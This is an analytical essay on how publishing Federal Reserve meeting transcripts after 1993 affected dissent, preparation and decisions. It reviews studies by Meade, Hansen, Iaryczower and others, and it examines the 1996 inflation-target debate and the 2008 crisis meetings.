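Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. According to a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock's group concluded that most kinds of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", in which people learn before they make up their minds that they will answer to somebody they respect, whose opinions they can't guess. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, summarizing Jonathan Haidt's account of the work, adds that people must also think the audience is well informed and wants accuracy.

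Later studies mostly support the view that accountability can help. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments and found many good effects on individual decisions. There is also newer evidence that people adjust what they say to a known audience. In online experiments in the United States, Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, found that people expressed less conservative views on gender and race when they knew their answers might be published.

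### What a reader years ahead resembles

A reader five years from now has some features of the audience that, on Tetlock's evidence, encourages careful thought over flattery. Committee members know about the reader before they speak, and they can't be sure what that reader will think about inflation or anything else. A longer delay should strengthen this effect by making the reader's opinions harder to guess.

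The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Many members of a committee that returns to the same question every few weeks have earlier positions to defend, and Tetlock and colleagues found that accountability made such people more one-sided. Members may also picture the future reader as a journalist looking for an embarrassing quotation rather than someone interested in accuracy. They also still face a known audience in the room, however long the release is delayed.

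People may also not respond to a distant reader at all. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes three tests in which participants judged whether the head of a bankrupt organization had mismanaged it. In the first two, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, the instructions included a notice that somebody would assess the participants' judgments. The notice had no measurable effect, and some people seem to have missed or ignored it. In the third test, some of the 85 judges and other legal professionals expected to explain their judgments face to face to colleagues and professors. Those people remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes, although their reasoning was no more connected. A rule that records will be published in five years seems closer to the written notice than to the face-to-face explanation.

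### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how long a committee's discussion stays closed. In the jar experiment, the observer knew the right answer and judged the voters within minutes. Renes and Visser brought in evaluators a few days later in two of their treatments, but never told the committee members that anyone would assess them, so the delay could not have affected how the members behaved.

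Conditions in the existing experiments also differ greatly from those in a central bank. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, students earned about 57 francs for two hours and had no job or public standing at risk. According to the 2022 study, 73% of accountability experiments used students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

An experimenter could test a lag without much difficulty by telling voters, before they spoke, whether observers would read the chat at once, a month later or a year later. If the experimenter paid everyone on the same date, any difference between the groups would come from how people feel about a later reader. If the experimenter instead paid people when the chat was read, any difference would also reflect how they discount future rewards.

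## How Federal Reserve meetings changed after 1993

After the autumn of 1993, Fed officials kept the same chair and meeting order, but they now expected outsiders to read what they said. Several teams of researchers have compared transcripts from before and after the change, and most find that the meetings became more scripted. The teams disagree about whether members also became less willing to oppose the chair, partly because they identify opposition differently.

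### Counting disagreement with Greenspan

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether publication discouraged members from disagreeing. It started from a herding model in which members speak in turn. In a closed meeting, a member whose evidence conflicts with what earlier speakers said can object and then vote with the majority, and outsiders will see only the vote. If outsiders can also read the discussion, they will judge her on the objection, so she has more reason to keep quiet. The model therefore predicts less voiced dissent, meaning disagreement expressed in discussion, whether or not the member then votes against the decision.

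To measure voiced dissent, Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. At these meetings Greenspan proposed an interest rate and a "bias", a hint about which way the committee was leaning for its next move. Meade noted whether each of the other members wanted a lower rate than Greenspan, the same rate or a higher one. This gave her 1,205 recorded preferences.

*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) first reported that voting members disagreed with Greenspan's rate 28% of the time and non-voting members 34% of the time. After two other economists spotted an error, Meade corrected the figures to 11.8% and 19.3%. Members still disagreed aloud more often than they formally dissented, which they did in 7.5% of votes. Meade suggests several reasons for the gap. A member may think a small disagreement isn't worth a formal dissent, or worry that many dissents would weaken the Fed. Some may feel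 they should support the chair, who has to defend the policy in Congress. Others may speak up to influence the next decision rather than the current one.

Voting probably explains less of the difference between voters and non-voters than it seems to. All the non-voters were regional presidents, while the voters included the governors, who seldom dissented in the later years. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) found in *Reading the Room with AI* that the same president disagrees as much in years with a vote as in years without one, although they warn that their test could miss a modest difference.

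Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used Meade's data to count dissents by voting members in the four years before and the four years after 1993. They left out 1993 because it is hard to say at which meeting members first knew that their words would become public.

| Voting members only | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
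| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Voiced dissent, then voted for Greenspan's rate | 27 | 16 | −41% |
| Meetings with three or more voiced dissents | 9 | 4 | −56% |

Voiced dissent fell from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. In the working paper that preceded their article, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported that members became more reluctant to disagree about both the interest rate and the bias.

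Votes are a useful check on this result because the Fed had published them all along. If the transcripts caused the fall in voiced dissent, dissenting votes should have stayed about the same, and Meade and Stasavage concluded that they did. In the raw counts, however, dissenting votes fell even more steeply than voiced dissents. Both findings could be right if the raw fall in dissenting votes came from changes in the economy or the committee's membership, which a statistical comparison can allow for. But those changes would probably have reduced voiced dissent too, so its raw fall of 44% likely overstates the effect of publication.

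The most telling row in the table shows how often members spoke against Greenspan's rate and then voted for it, because only a transcript could reveal that kind of dissent. It fell from 8.3% of opinions to 5.0%. Even if all the opinions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The counts therefore suggest a chilling effect but don't establish one.

Meade and Stasavage also wrote, in an article for VoxEU, that members often interrupted one another and spoke off the cuff before 1993, and relied more on prepared statements afterward. Howes, Dordal and colleagues (2025) say that releasing the transcripts sterilized the conversation, but they studied the committee's debates from 1966 to 1990, before the change.

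### Measuring the conversation by computer

Hansen and colleagues used a computer to measure these changes in style. They counted the words, questions, numbers and statements (turns at speaking) in each member's contribution. For other measures, they used topic modeling, which sorts text by subject without a preset list of subjects.

Topic modeling helps because the same word can belong to different subjects. A search for "growth", for example, will return remarks about wages as well as the whole economy. A topic model groups words that tend to appear together into weighted lists, called topics. The same word can appear in several lists, and the model represents each speech as a mixture of topics. Hansen and colleagues set the number of topics at 40. Many were easy to recognize, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices, although the researchers supplied those labels.

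Most topics reveal little about what policy a member wants. Talk about regional conditions, for example, took up 8.3% of the economic round, because each president usually reports on their own region, but only 0.4% of the policy round. The researchers therefore used Meade's coding to find the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan. They kept twelve for the economic round and ten for the policy round. These topics covered about a third of the discussion in each round. The researchers could then use a member's mix of topics in the policy round to estimate the probability that the member was not dissenting.

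The study compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. It followed only the 19 members who were serving when the change came, so that new arrivals would not drive the results. It also controlled for recessions, economic uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates.

The table below gives their results for the simple counts. The "average change" columns compare members with their own earlier behavior. The "newcomers" columns show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

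| | Economic round: average change | Economic round: newcomers | Policy round: average change | Policy round: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | (+1%) | +30% | (+17%) |
| Statements | (−10%) | (−6%) | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | (−3%) | (−3%) | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Before the change, a typical member spoke about six times in the policy round, used about 300 words and asked between one and two questions. Afterward, a typical member spoke about five times, used about 400 words and asked one question. Members gave longer speeches with more figures and questioned one another less.

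On average, however, these members did not become less likely to dissent. The estimated probability that a member dissented rose by about one percentage point, a change so small that it could easily be chance.

This seems to contradict Meade and Stasavage, but the two teams measured different things. Meade counted members who said they wanted a different interest rate. The topic model identifies members who talk about the subjects dissenters usually raise. Suppose a member used to warn about inflation and then ask for a higher rate. If she later gave the same warning but accepted Greenspan's proposal, Meade would count one fewer dissent, while the topic model would show hardly any change. Both results could therefore be right if members kept raising their concerns but openly disagreed with the chair less often.

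Turnover could also explain some of the difference. Hansen and colleagues followed the same 19 people, while the counts by Swank and colleagues cover everyone who voted. Governors account for 12 of the 21 voiced dissents that disappeared, and the Board's membership was changing at the time. In 1994, for example, Janet Yellen and Alan Blinder replaced Wayne Angell and David Mullins. If some of the departing governors had been more argumentative than their successors, voiced dissent would have fallen without anyone becoming more cautious.

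### Newcomers and veterans

Because so much else was changing, Hansen and colleagues based their test of career concerns on newcomers, whom publication should affect most. They measured experience as years worked anywhere in the Federal Reserve System. Donald Kohn, for example, had more than 30 years' experience when he joined the committee in 2002, and outsiders already had a good idea of his ability.

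The researchers then compared how newcomers' behavior changed with how veterans' behavior changed at the same meetings. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession, cancels out in this comparison. They also adjusted for each member's usual way of speaking, so a newcomer who was already a famous economist would not distort the result.

In the economic round, newcomers seem to have prepared more. Their use of numbers rose much more than veterans' did, and so did the share of their time spent discussing data (by 24%). The subjects they raised also became less like their colleagues'. Hansen and colleagues read this as the discipline effect, since someone who has studied the economy more closely between meetings will bring more figures and notice things that others missed.

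Relative to veterans, newcomers made fewer statements and asked fewer questions in the policy round after 1993 than before. They didn't use fewer words, so they gave their views in a few long speeches. They also covered a narrower range of subjects and, on one of three measures of similarity, spoke more like the rest of the committee. Their estimated probability of dissenting fell by about three percentage points relative to veterans. The researchers interpret these changes as a conformity effect, which means agreeing with the group or its chair to avoid looking wrong or incompetent.

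The evidence on dissent is the least robust. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's coding instead of their estimated probability, the difference between newcomers and veterans pointed the same way but was no longer significant. It also lost significance when they used 70 topics instead of 40, although its size was similar. The fall in newcomers' statements and questions is better evidence, because it comes from simple counts and doesn't depend on how a computer recognizes dissent.

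They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. If the behavior of newcomers and veterans had already been diverging, the false date should have produced similar results. It produced only one significant effect, on the number of words in the policy round.

One result of this test casts some doubt on the discipline effect. At the false date, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic round rose by 47.5% relative to veterans', nearly the same as at the real date. The estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and Hansen and colleagues treat it as noise, but newcomers may already have been using more numbers before they knew about the transcripts. In the policy round, newcomers' use of numbers fell at the false date, so the later rise there is more convincing.

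The main results remained when the researchers changed which members and meetings they included. The effects were mostly larger without the four members who had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993, and somewhat weaker without each member's first few meetings. Kevin Warsh had objected that inexperience would matter only in a member's first six months, but most of the pattern remained when those months were excluded.

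### Did the committee learn more from its newcomers?

If newcomers prepared better but took less part in the debate, the committee might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring influence. They counted a member as influential if influential colleagues later talked about the same subjects, much as Google's method for ranking web pages counts a page as important if other important pages link to it.

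For every pair of members, the researchers measured how closely the subjects one raised in the economic round matched those the other raised in the policy round that followed. They then scored each member by how well his or her subjects predicted those of colleagues, giving more weight to colleagues with high scores. They repeated the calculation across meetings, comparing what a member said in one policy round with what others said in the next.

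After 1993, newcomers became more influential relative to veterans. Their influence within a meeting rose by between 2% and 7%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on the next meeting rose by between 1% and 6%. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by between 2% and 12%. This matters because the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy that he opposed. There was only weak evidence that they influenced him more within a single meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newcomers' extra preparation added more information than their caution took away, so discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

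However, a member can seem influential on this measure without persuading anyone. The committee often discusses the same subjects from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who started keeping to the usual agenda would sound more like both the current meeting and the next one, which would count as influence. In fact, the largest rise in influence between meetings appears on the same similarity measure that shows newcomers becoming more like their colleagues. The results within meetings are less open to this objection, because in the economic round newcomers became less like their colleagues, yet the subjects they raised better predicted what the committee discussed afterward.

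Even if newcomers did influence the discussion more, the measure covers only the subjects that members raised. It can't detect doubts that newcomers kept to themselves, or show whether colleagues took up a newcomer's subject to support the newcomer's view or to argue against it. Better-prepared members may have given the committee more to think about while also being less likely to say that the chair was wrong.

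### Where the governors' disagreement went

Governors cast 16 dissenting votes in 1989–92 and two in 1994–97. They might have become more reluctant to disagree in the recorded meeting, or they might have moved their arguments elsewhere. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) presents a model in which publishing meeting records leads members to settle their differences in an unrecorded pre-meeting.

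The committee in the model has two governors, who work in the same city, and one president, who works elsewhere. They must decide whether to change the interest rate. As in Visser and Swank's model, they care about their reputations, and conflicting evidence is a sign that somebody is incompetent.

Suppose each of three members has a 50% chance of being competent and the public hears everything they say. If all three agree, the public raises its estimate of that chance to 64% for each member. If one disagrees with the other two, the estimate falls to 17% for that member and stays at 50% for the others. If the recorded meeting were the only one, publication would work as intended. Members would still do best by reporting their evidence honestly, because each one's evidence is more likely to match the others' than to contradict it.

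But neither governor wants to risk being the odd one out. They can freely compare their evidence before the recorded meeting and, if it conflicts, choose one position that both will defend there, which leaves only the president at risk of being alone.

A pre-meeting can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the committee should change the rate whenever at least two members have favorable evidence. If the governors' evidence conflicts, the president's evidence should decide. But if the governors agree on a joint position beforehand, they make the decision without that evidence. Under this rule, they will hold a pre-meeting only if they care enough about their reputations to accept a worse decision.

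How much the public learns depends on who can attend the pre-meeting. If all three members attend, the recorded meeting becomes a formality and the public learns no more than it did when meetings were closed. If only the governors attend, the public still learns about disagreements between them and the president, but not between the governors themselves.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in a memoir quoted by Swank and colleagues that Greenspan visited the governors before FOMC meetings and later used the Board's Monday meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. The presidents did not take part. Voiced dissents fell by 71% among governors but by only 29% among voting presidents, from 31 to 22, which fits this account.

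This evidence shows that pre-meetings took place, but not that publication caused them. Meyer arrived more than two years after the change and could not have seen what Greenspan did before it. The counts are also so small that one or two habitual dissenters leaving could have changed them considerably.

Pre-meetings among governors also can't explain why the presidents behaved differently. When Hansen and colleagues dropped every governor except Greenspan from their analysis, their main results became stronger. The presidents had little chance to argue in private as a group. The committee follows rules close to those of the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 open-meetings law that prohibits a pre-meeting of the whole committee but allows conversations between two members. Publication may have both led governors to argue elsewhere and made newer presidents more guarded in the meeting itself.

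Swank and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that herding is the main explanation. Members who wanted to follow the others would wait to hear them before deciding what to say, so herding should have led to fewer prepared statements. Instead, members prepared more. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a president could read a prepared analysis of the economy and then agree with Greenspan on policy, and a governor who already knew Greenspan's view could write down his agreement the day before.

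Swank and colleagues also checked whether members disagreed less because decisions had become easier. The committee departed from the bias it had announced at the previous meeting eight times in 1994–97 but only five times in 1989–92. In the longer 2006 version of their paper, they also compared interest rates with Taylor rules, which are formulas that suggest a rate based on inflation and the strength of the economy. Different measures of the economy's strength gave a range of suggested rates, and the actual rate fell outside that range in twelve quarters of the later period and seven of the earlier one. They conclude that decisions probably became harder. But members don't necessarily disagree about unusual decisions, so they may still have had less to argue about after 1993.

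### Evidence from a longer period and from the minutes

Gardner and Woolley (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. They studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did. They measured deliberation by how often members used words that signal a reason or a conclusion. After controlling for the chair, the economy and other influences, they found no separate effect of publication on how often members used these words. Members used them more when they shared speaking time more equally and when they disagreed more often. Gardner and Woolley also found no significant effect of publication on disagreement.

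Their study has an advantage over the others because it covers several chairs, so it can partly separate the effect of a chair's style from the effect of the transcripts. But people can use as many reasoning words in a prepared speech as in a live argument, perhaps more, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that members questioned one another less. Hansen and colleagues point out that Gardner and Woolley's data also show fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript, which suggests longer speeches and less exchange.

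Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg used linear algebra to track how the text of the meetings changed over time, both as a whole and in separate parts. In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), they explain that they avoided "black-box" machine learning because it is hard to learn and understand. Hansen and colleagues include this study among those that compare average behavior before and after 1993, a comparison that makes it hard to separate the effects of publication from those of other changes.

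The newest evidence comes from Ortiz and Rodrigo, who report that the 1993 reform halved the disagreement recorded in the minutes. They measured disagreement with an index that Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang built by training a computer model on the language of members who formally dissented. The drop they report is close to the 44% fall in voiced dissent in Meade's data, which come from a different kind of document.

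The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the minutes are the staff's summary. If the minutes record less disagreement, members may have disagreed less, or staff may have described their disagreements differently. Ortiz and Rodrigo also found that disagreement in the minutes helps predict economic growth, while a similar score from the transcripts does not. The two records seem to contain different information, so the minutes can't simply substitute for the transcripts.

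### What else changed at the same time

The Fed began lightly editing transcripts only after 1993. Part of the 16% fall in the number of statements could therefore come from editors removing short interruptions. But light editing would hardly have made the speeches 30% longer or added figures to them. It could explain the difference between newcomers and veterans only if editors cut more of the newcomers' remarks, and they had no obvious reason to do so.

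The committee also became more academic, as President Clinton appointed economists such as Blinder and Yellen to the Board. Hansen and colleagues followed only the members who were already there, so they did not count the new governors' own habits as an effect of publication. The existing members might still have started citing more data because their new colleagues did. But the differences between newcomers and veterans stayed much the same when the researchers allowed for the number of other members with doctorates.

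Economists' ideas about interest rates were changing too. John Taylor published his rule for setting rates in 1993, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that it may have made discussions narrower and more technical at every central bank. This could explain some of the average rise in the use of numbers. Comparing newcomers with veterans removes this effect if everyone adopted the new methods at the same speed. If newcomers adopted them faster, which seems plausible, the researchers would mistake some of the effect of the new methods for a response to publication.

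Members also talked less between meetings. In the eight years that Hansen and colleagues studied, the committee held 16 conference calls about the economy or policy before November 1993 and five afterward. Because these calls might have changed what members said at the next meeting, the researchers repeated their analysis without the meetings that followed one. The overall pattern remained, although some results lost statistical significance.

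Greenspan's growing authority is harder to rule out, since he may have become more dominant as his reputation grew during the years that Meade and Stasavage and Hansen and colleagues studied. Newcomers would probably defer to a famous chair more than veterans would, whether or not the transcripts were going to be published. That would produce the same pattern in the policy round as career concerns, so comparing newcomers with veterans would not separate the two explanations. It would not explain why newcomers brought more figures to the economic round, so it is a better alternative to the conformity effect than to the discipline effect. Gardner and Woolley's finding about the importance of leaders makes this explanation more credible. To rule it out, researchers would need a similar committee whose meetings stayed private, and none of these studies had one.

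These studies also can't show how long a lag should be, because they only compare meetings where members expected no release with meetings where they expected release after about five years. The 29% fall in questions, for example, is at most the effect of going from no expected release to a five-year lag. If members care less about readers who are further in the future, discounting by 5% for each year, a ten-year lag would have reduced questions by about 23%. If they dislike having a permanent record under their names, however long the delay, a ten-year lag would have had the same effect as a five-year one. The Fed has kept the five-year rule ever since. The actual waits for January and December transcripts differ by almost a year, but that difference is probably too small to show how members respond to delay.

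## Effects on decisions and on what the public learns

Changes in how much members question one another and how well they prepare may not affect how well they set interest rates. To judge the 1993 change by its results, researchers need a way to tell whether a recommendation was right. Iaryczower and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt at this and concluded that publication improved members' recommendations.

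They collected 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. About 22% differed from the committee's decision, although members dissented in only 7% of formal votes. The researchers classified each recommendation as favoring a higher or a lower interest rate.

### Estimating whether recommendations improved

A structural model uses equations with unknown quantities to describe how people make a choice. Researchers look for the values that best reproduce what people did. They can then change one condition, such as who will see the recommendations, and calculate what the same people would have done.

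In this model, the economy at each meeting is either in a boom, which calls for the higher rate, or in a recession, which calls for the lower one. Each member has private, imperfect evidence about which it is, and recommends the higher rate if

P(boom) ≥ π + Δ · R

P(boom) is the member's own estimate of the chance of a boom, and π is the member's leaning. An even-handed member has a π of 0.5, while a member with a π of 0.6 worries more about high rates in a recession and wants to be 60% sure of a boom before raising rates. Δ measures how much the member cares about reputation, and R is the reputation the member expects to gain by recommending the lower rate instead of the higher one.

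Members in the model want outsiders to think that they are experts who always know the state of the economy. If outsiders know that a member leans toward low rates, she does little to convince them of her expertise by calling for low rates again, and more by calling for a higher rate, so R is negative. If R is −0.02 and Δ is 5, the threshold of the member with a π of 0.6 falls to 0.5, and she acts as if she had no leaning.

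Data from only one period would let the researchers estimate a member's threshold, but not how much of it came from leaning and how much from reputation. The 1993 change lets them separate the two. In the model, outsiders before 1993 saw only the committee's decision, so a recommendation affected a member's reputation only if it might tip the majority. Afterward, outsiders could see every recommendation. R therefore changed, while the researchers assume that π and Δ stayed the same for a given kind of member, which gives them two equations for two unknowns.

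A recommendation counts as correct if it matches the state of the economy. Nobody observes that state directly, so the researchers infer it from the staff's forecasts, other economic data and the recommendations. They estimate each member's chance of being correct in a boom and in a recession, then average the two, weighted by how likely each state was at that meeting.

They then calculated how accurate members would have been under each rule at every meeting from 1970 to 2008. Publication made members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms, with a net benefit throughout the period. The researchers plot this benefit for each meeting but don't give an average.

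Most of the gain came from members hiding their leanings. Governors tended to favor lower rates and regional presidents higher ones. Under secrecy, their recommendations reflected these leanings almost fully, while publication moved both groups toward the middle. Some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 may therefore have been bias.

Publication also had a drawback involving the regional presidents. Before 1993, unemployment in a president's own region had no measurable effect on what he or she recommended, but afterward it did. When regional unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, a typical president now recommended an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the one the committee adopted; when regional unemployment was 3.35 points above the national rate, the recommendation was 0.14 points below the committee's. Iaryczower and colleagues infer that presidents were partly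 trying to impress people at home. In their simulations, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes under publication but made no difference under secrecy.

### What the result depends on

The measure of accuracy is the weakest part of the study. Because the researchers infer the right answer partly from how far members agree, they have to assume that members make their mistakes independently. Two members who are each right 80% of the time and judge independently will agree 68% of the time. If the second starts copying the first 44% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time but be no more accurate. A researcher who assumed independence would conclude that each was right 90% of the time. FOMC members read the same staff forecast, and most of them heard Greenspan's preference before giving their own. If publication made them more likely to follow him, the researchers may have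 counted some of that conformity as accuracy.

The model's favorable result is also close to being an assumption. In the model, members want to resemble an expert who is never biased, so the more they care about reputation, the more even-handed they become. If they wanted to impress outsiders who admired toughness on inflation, or loyalty to the politicians who appointed them, the same concern could make their recommendations worse. The presidents' response to regional unemployment suggests that the audience does matter.

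Members' leanings may also have changed over time. In the model, these leanings can vary with a member's career background, regional bank and similar characteristics, but not with the decade. The gap between the highest and lowest rates that members recommended at a meeting averaged 1.72 percentage points under Paul Volcker, who chaired the Fed from 1979 to 1987, and 0.21 points under Greenspan. Much of this narrowing reflects a calmer economy. But if economists' views were also converging, some of the moderation that the researchers attribute to publication might have happened without it.

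The study's overall verdict counts a mistake in a boom as no worse than a mistake in a recession, so someone who feared inflation much more than unemployment could accept every estimate and still prefer secrecy. Like the other studies of the 1993 change, this one can't show how long a lag should be. It gives good reason to doubt that the loss of dissent made policy worse, but doesn't establish that publication improved it.

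### What investors lost by waiting

Delay hurts people who borrow, lend or invest based on where they think interest rates are going. *Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors*, a New York Fed staff report by Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023), estimates how much better investors could have predicted rates if the Fed had released its transcripts and staff forecasts immediately.

The researchers first estimated what interest rates investors expected, using the prices of futures contracts. These contracts pay out according to the federal funds rate in a particular month, so their prices show roughly what rate traders expect. The researchers used prices from the day after each meeting, when traders knew the decision but not the discussion.

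Next, the researchers used language models to label sentences from the discussion by subject and tone (positive, negative or neutral). They trained these models on about 2,350 sentences from Fed documents that analysts at the New York Fed had labeled. For each meeting, they calculated how often members raised each subject and how positive or negative they sounded about it. They then combined these measures with the futures prices and the staff forecasts in a forecasting model. To predict each rate, they trained the forecasting model only on meetings whose outcomes were already known by then.

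The table shows the typical size of the errors, in percentage points. Each figure is the square root of the average squared error that Fischer and colleagues report for one of their two forecasting methods. The periods of falling rates are November 2000 to July 2003 and July 2007 to December 2008.

| Months ahead | Rates falling: futures market | Rates falling: with the latest meeting's records | Rates falling: with the previous meeting's records | Rates rising: futures market | Rates rising: with the latest meeting's records |
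|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

When the Fed was cutting rates, the records would have reduced the typical error in six-month rate forecasts by more than a quarter. The model predicted up to 1.25 percentage points of cuts that the market missed six months ahead, and up to 1.75 points nine months ahead. The records would not have helped when rates were rising.

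Investors underestimated how strongly Fed officials would react to bad news, and this mattered more than not knowing the Fed's view of the economy. The staff forecasts added little, and when rates were falling they pointed toward higher rates than the market expected. In 2007 and 2008, one of the most useful clues was how often members brought up financial stability.

The minutes didn't make up for the missing transcripts. Fischer and colleagues tested whether an investor could have worked out a transcript's tone from the minutes of the same meeting. When the Fed was cutting rates, the minutes made the discussion seem more positive than it was.

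These estimates probably overstate what investors lost. They rest on only two periods of falling rates, and nobody in 2001 had the language models that the researchers used. The researchers also assume that members would have spoken the same way if the transcripts had come out immediately, which the evidence from 1993 makes hard to believe. Immediate release might also have made the 2008 panic worse, because the most useful material from that year was officials' talk about the weakness of the financial system.

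Most of this loss occurs soon after the meeting. Records from the previous meeting, usually six or seven weeks old, would have helped investors about a third less at the six-month horizon. After nine months, every rate in the table is known, so cutting the lag from five years to three would recover none of the loss. Franker minutes might recover some of it.

### The inflation goal of 1996

A transcript that is useless to investors can still be valuable for showing what a committee meant. In July 1996 the FOMC debated what its legal duty to pursue "price stability" required. Greenspan defined the term as a state in which expected price changes do not affect business or household decisions. In an exchange reproduced in Wrightson ICAP's *Price Stability*, Janet Yellen, then a governor, asked him to "put a number on that". He said zero, if inflation was properly measured. Yellen replied that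 the committee should move slowly toward 2%, given the imperfect measures it had.

A strong majority seemed to support 2%, according to the Richmond Fed. The Jordan Times quotes Greenspan's summary: "we have now all agreed on 2 per cent". He then warned members that they would face more problems than they expected if the figure "gets out of this room".

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), published seven weeks after the meeting, recorded that members wanted to reduce inflation further and that some considered the best long-run level "an unsettled issue". This was accurate, since some members wanted to go below 2%. But a reader could not have learned from this account of the committee's long-run aims that it had settled on 2% for the time being.

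Under the five-year rule, the transcript stayed closed until after 2001. The Fed formally adopted the 2% target only in 2012. The Atlanta Fed's *Fed and Inflation* (2026) explains that a fixed target helps convince markets and the public that the Fed means to keep prices stable. If so, the public went without some of that reassurance for years.

Releasing the transcript did not end the uncertainty. Goodfriend (2003) was still urging the Fed to acknowledge publicly that it gave priority to low inflation. The transcript shows what members wanted in 1996, but it doesn't commit their successors.

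Critics have since used the transcript to challenge how the Fed interprets its goal. Around 2021, after the Fed had spent years trying to raise inflation to 2%, a commentary from the Independent Institute used the 1996 debate to question why price stability should mean rising prices at all. The Jordan Times commentary points out that nobody in 1996 argued for pushing inflation up if it fell below 2%.

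The July 1996 transcript is a good guide to the committee's views on how far to bring inflation down, but a much weaker guide to the later question of what to do if inflation stayed too low. Members expected consumer prices to rise by 3% or more that year, so they had little reason to address that later question. Yellen did warn that very low inflation might permanently raise unemployment, which could be a reason to avoid it.

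### The crisis meetings of 2008

The 2008 transcripts, which the Fed published on February 21, 2014, are more useful for judging how well officials did their jobs. In August 2008, James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, told colleagues that the risk to the financial system had "fallen dramatically" and that the committee should worry about it less, according to Calculated Risk (2014), in *Weekend Reading*. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the following month.

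The committee met on September 16, the day after the bankruptcy, and left its main interest rate at 2%. Its chief forecaster, David Stockton, said he did not think there had been "a significant change in the basic outlook", as the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. The journalist Matthew O'Brien counted 129 mentions of inflation at that meeting and four of systemic risks or crises, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review*.

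The transcripts reflect better on other officials. In January 2008, Yellen, by then president of the San Francisco Fed, warned that the country was "if not beyond, at the brink of recession", according to The Hill's *Transcripts show Fed shock at '08 collapse*. Minutes that leave out names would have hidden both her foresight and Bullard's mistake.

The transcript also lets readers judge members more fairly than they could from hindsight alone. Members were working from a forecast that growth would slowly pick up, so some of the blame for leaving rates alone belongs to the forecast. A word count is a poor substitute for reading the arguments, and it can't show what officials were doing elsewhere. On the same day, the Fed agreed to rescue the insurer AIG, a decision the FOMC did not make. *Fed transcripts from 2008 reveal inner workings* (2014) notes that the transcripts cover 14 official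 meetings but none of that year's telephone calls or informal gatherings.

The September meeting also shows a weakness in how Iaryczower and colleagues infer which decisions were correct, because the forecasts and members' recommendations they rely on can both be wrong at the same time.

### Who could still answer for it

Officials are accountable in office while somebody can still question them, refuse them another term or remove them. After that, only their reputations are at stake, and they are accountable to history. By the time the 2008 transcripts came out, most chances to hold officials accountable in office had passed.

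Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed through the crisis, had left three weeks earlier, when his term expired on January 31, according to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014). The Senate had confirmed him for that second term in January 2010. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, later that year. Lawmakers wrote it without access to Bernanke's remarks to the committee on September 16, 2008. American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* reports that he said the government should ideally decide before a crisis when and on what terms to step in.

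Yellen succeeded him that February. At her nomination hearing in late 2013, the committee's chairman praised her record as an accurate forecaster (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-125*). Senators confirmed her about six weeks before they could check that record against the transcripts of what she had said in 2008. The transcripts would probably have helped her, but the senators could not have known that.

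Some people who spoke at the 2008 meetings could still have been held to account in 2014. The minutes of the July 2014 meeting, reposted in Estrategias de Inversión's *Actas Fed*, list Yellen, Bullard and several other presidents from 2008 among those present. Congress could question Yellen whenever she testified. Bullard, who kept his post until 2023, needed reappointment every five years, but his bank's directors and the Board of Governors made that decision, and the governors of 2008 had heard him in person.

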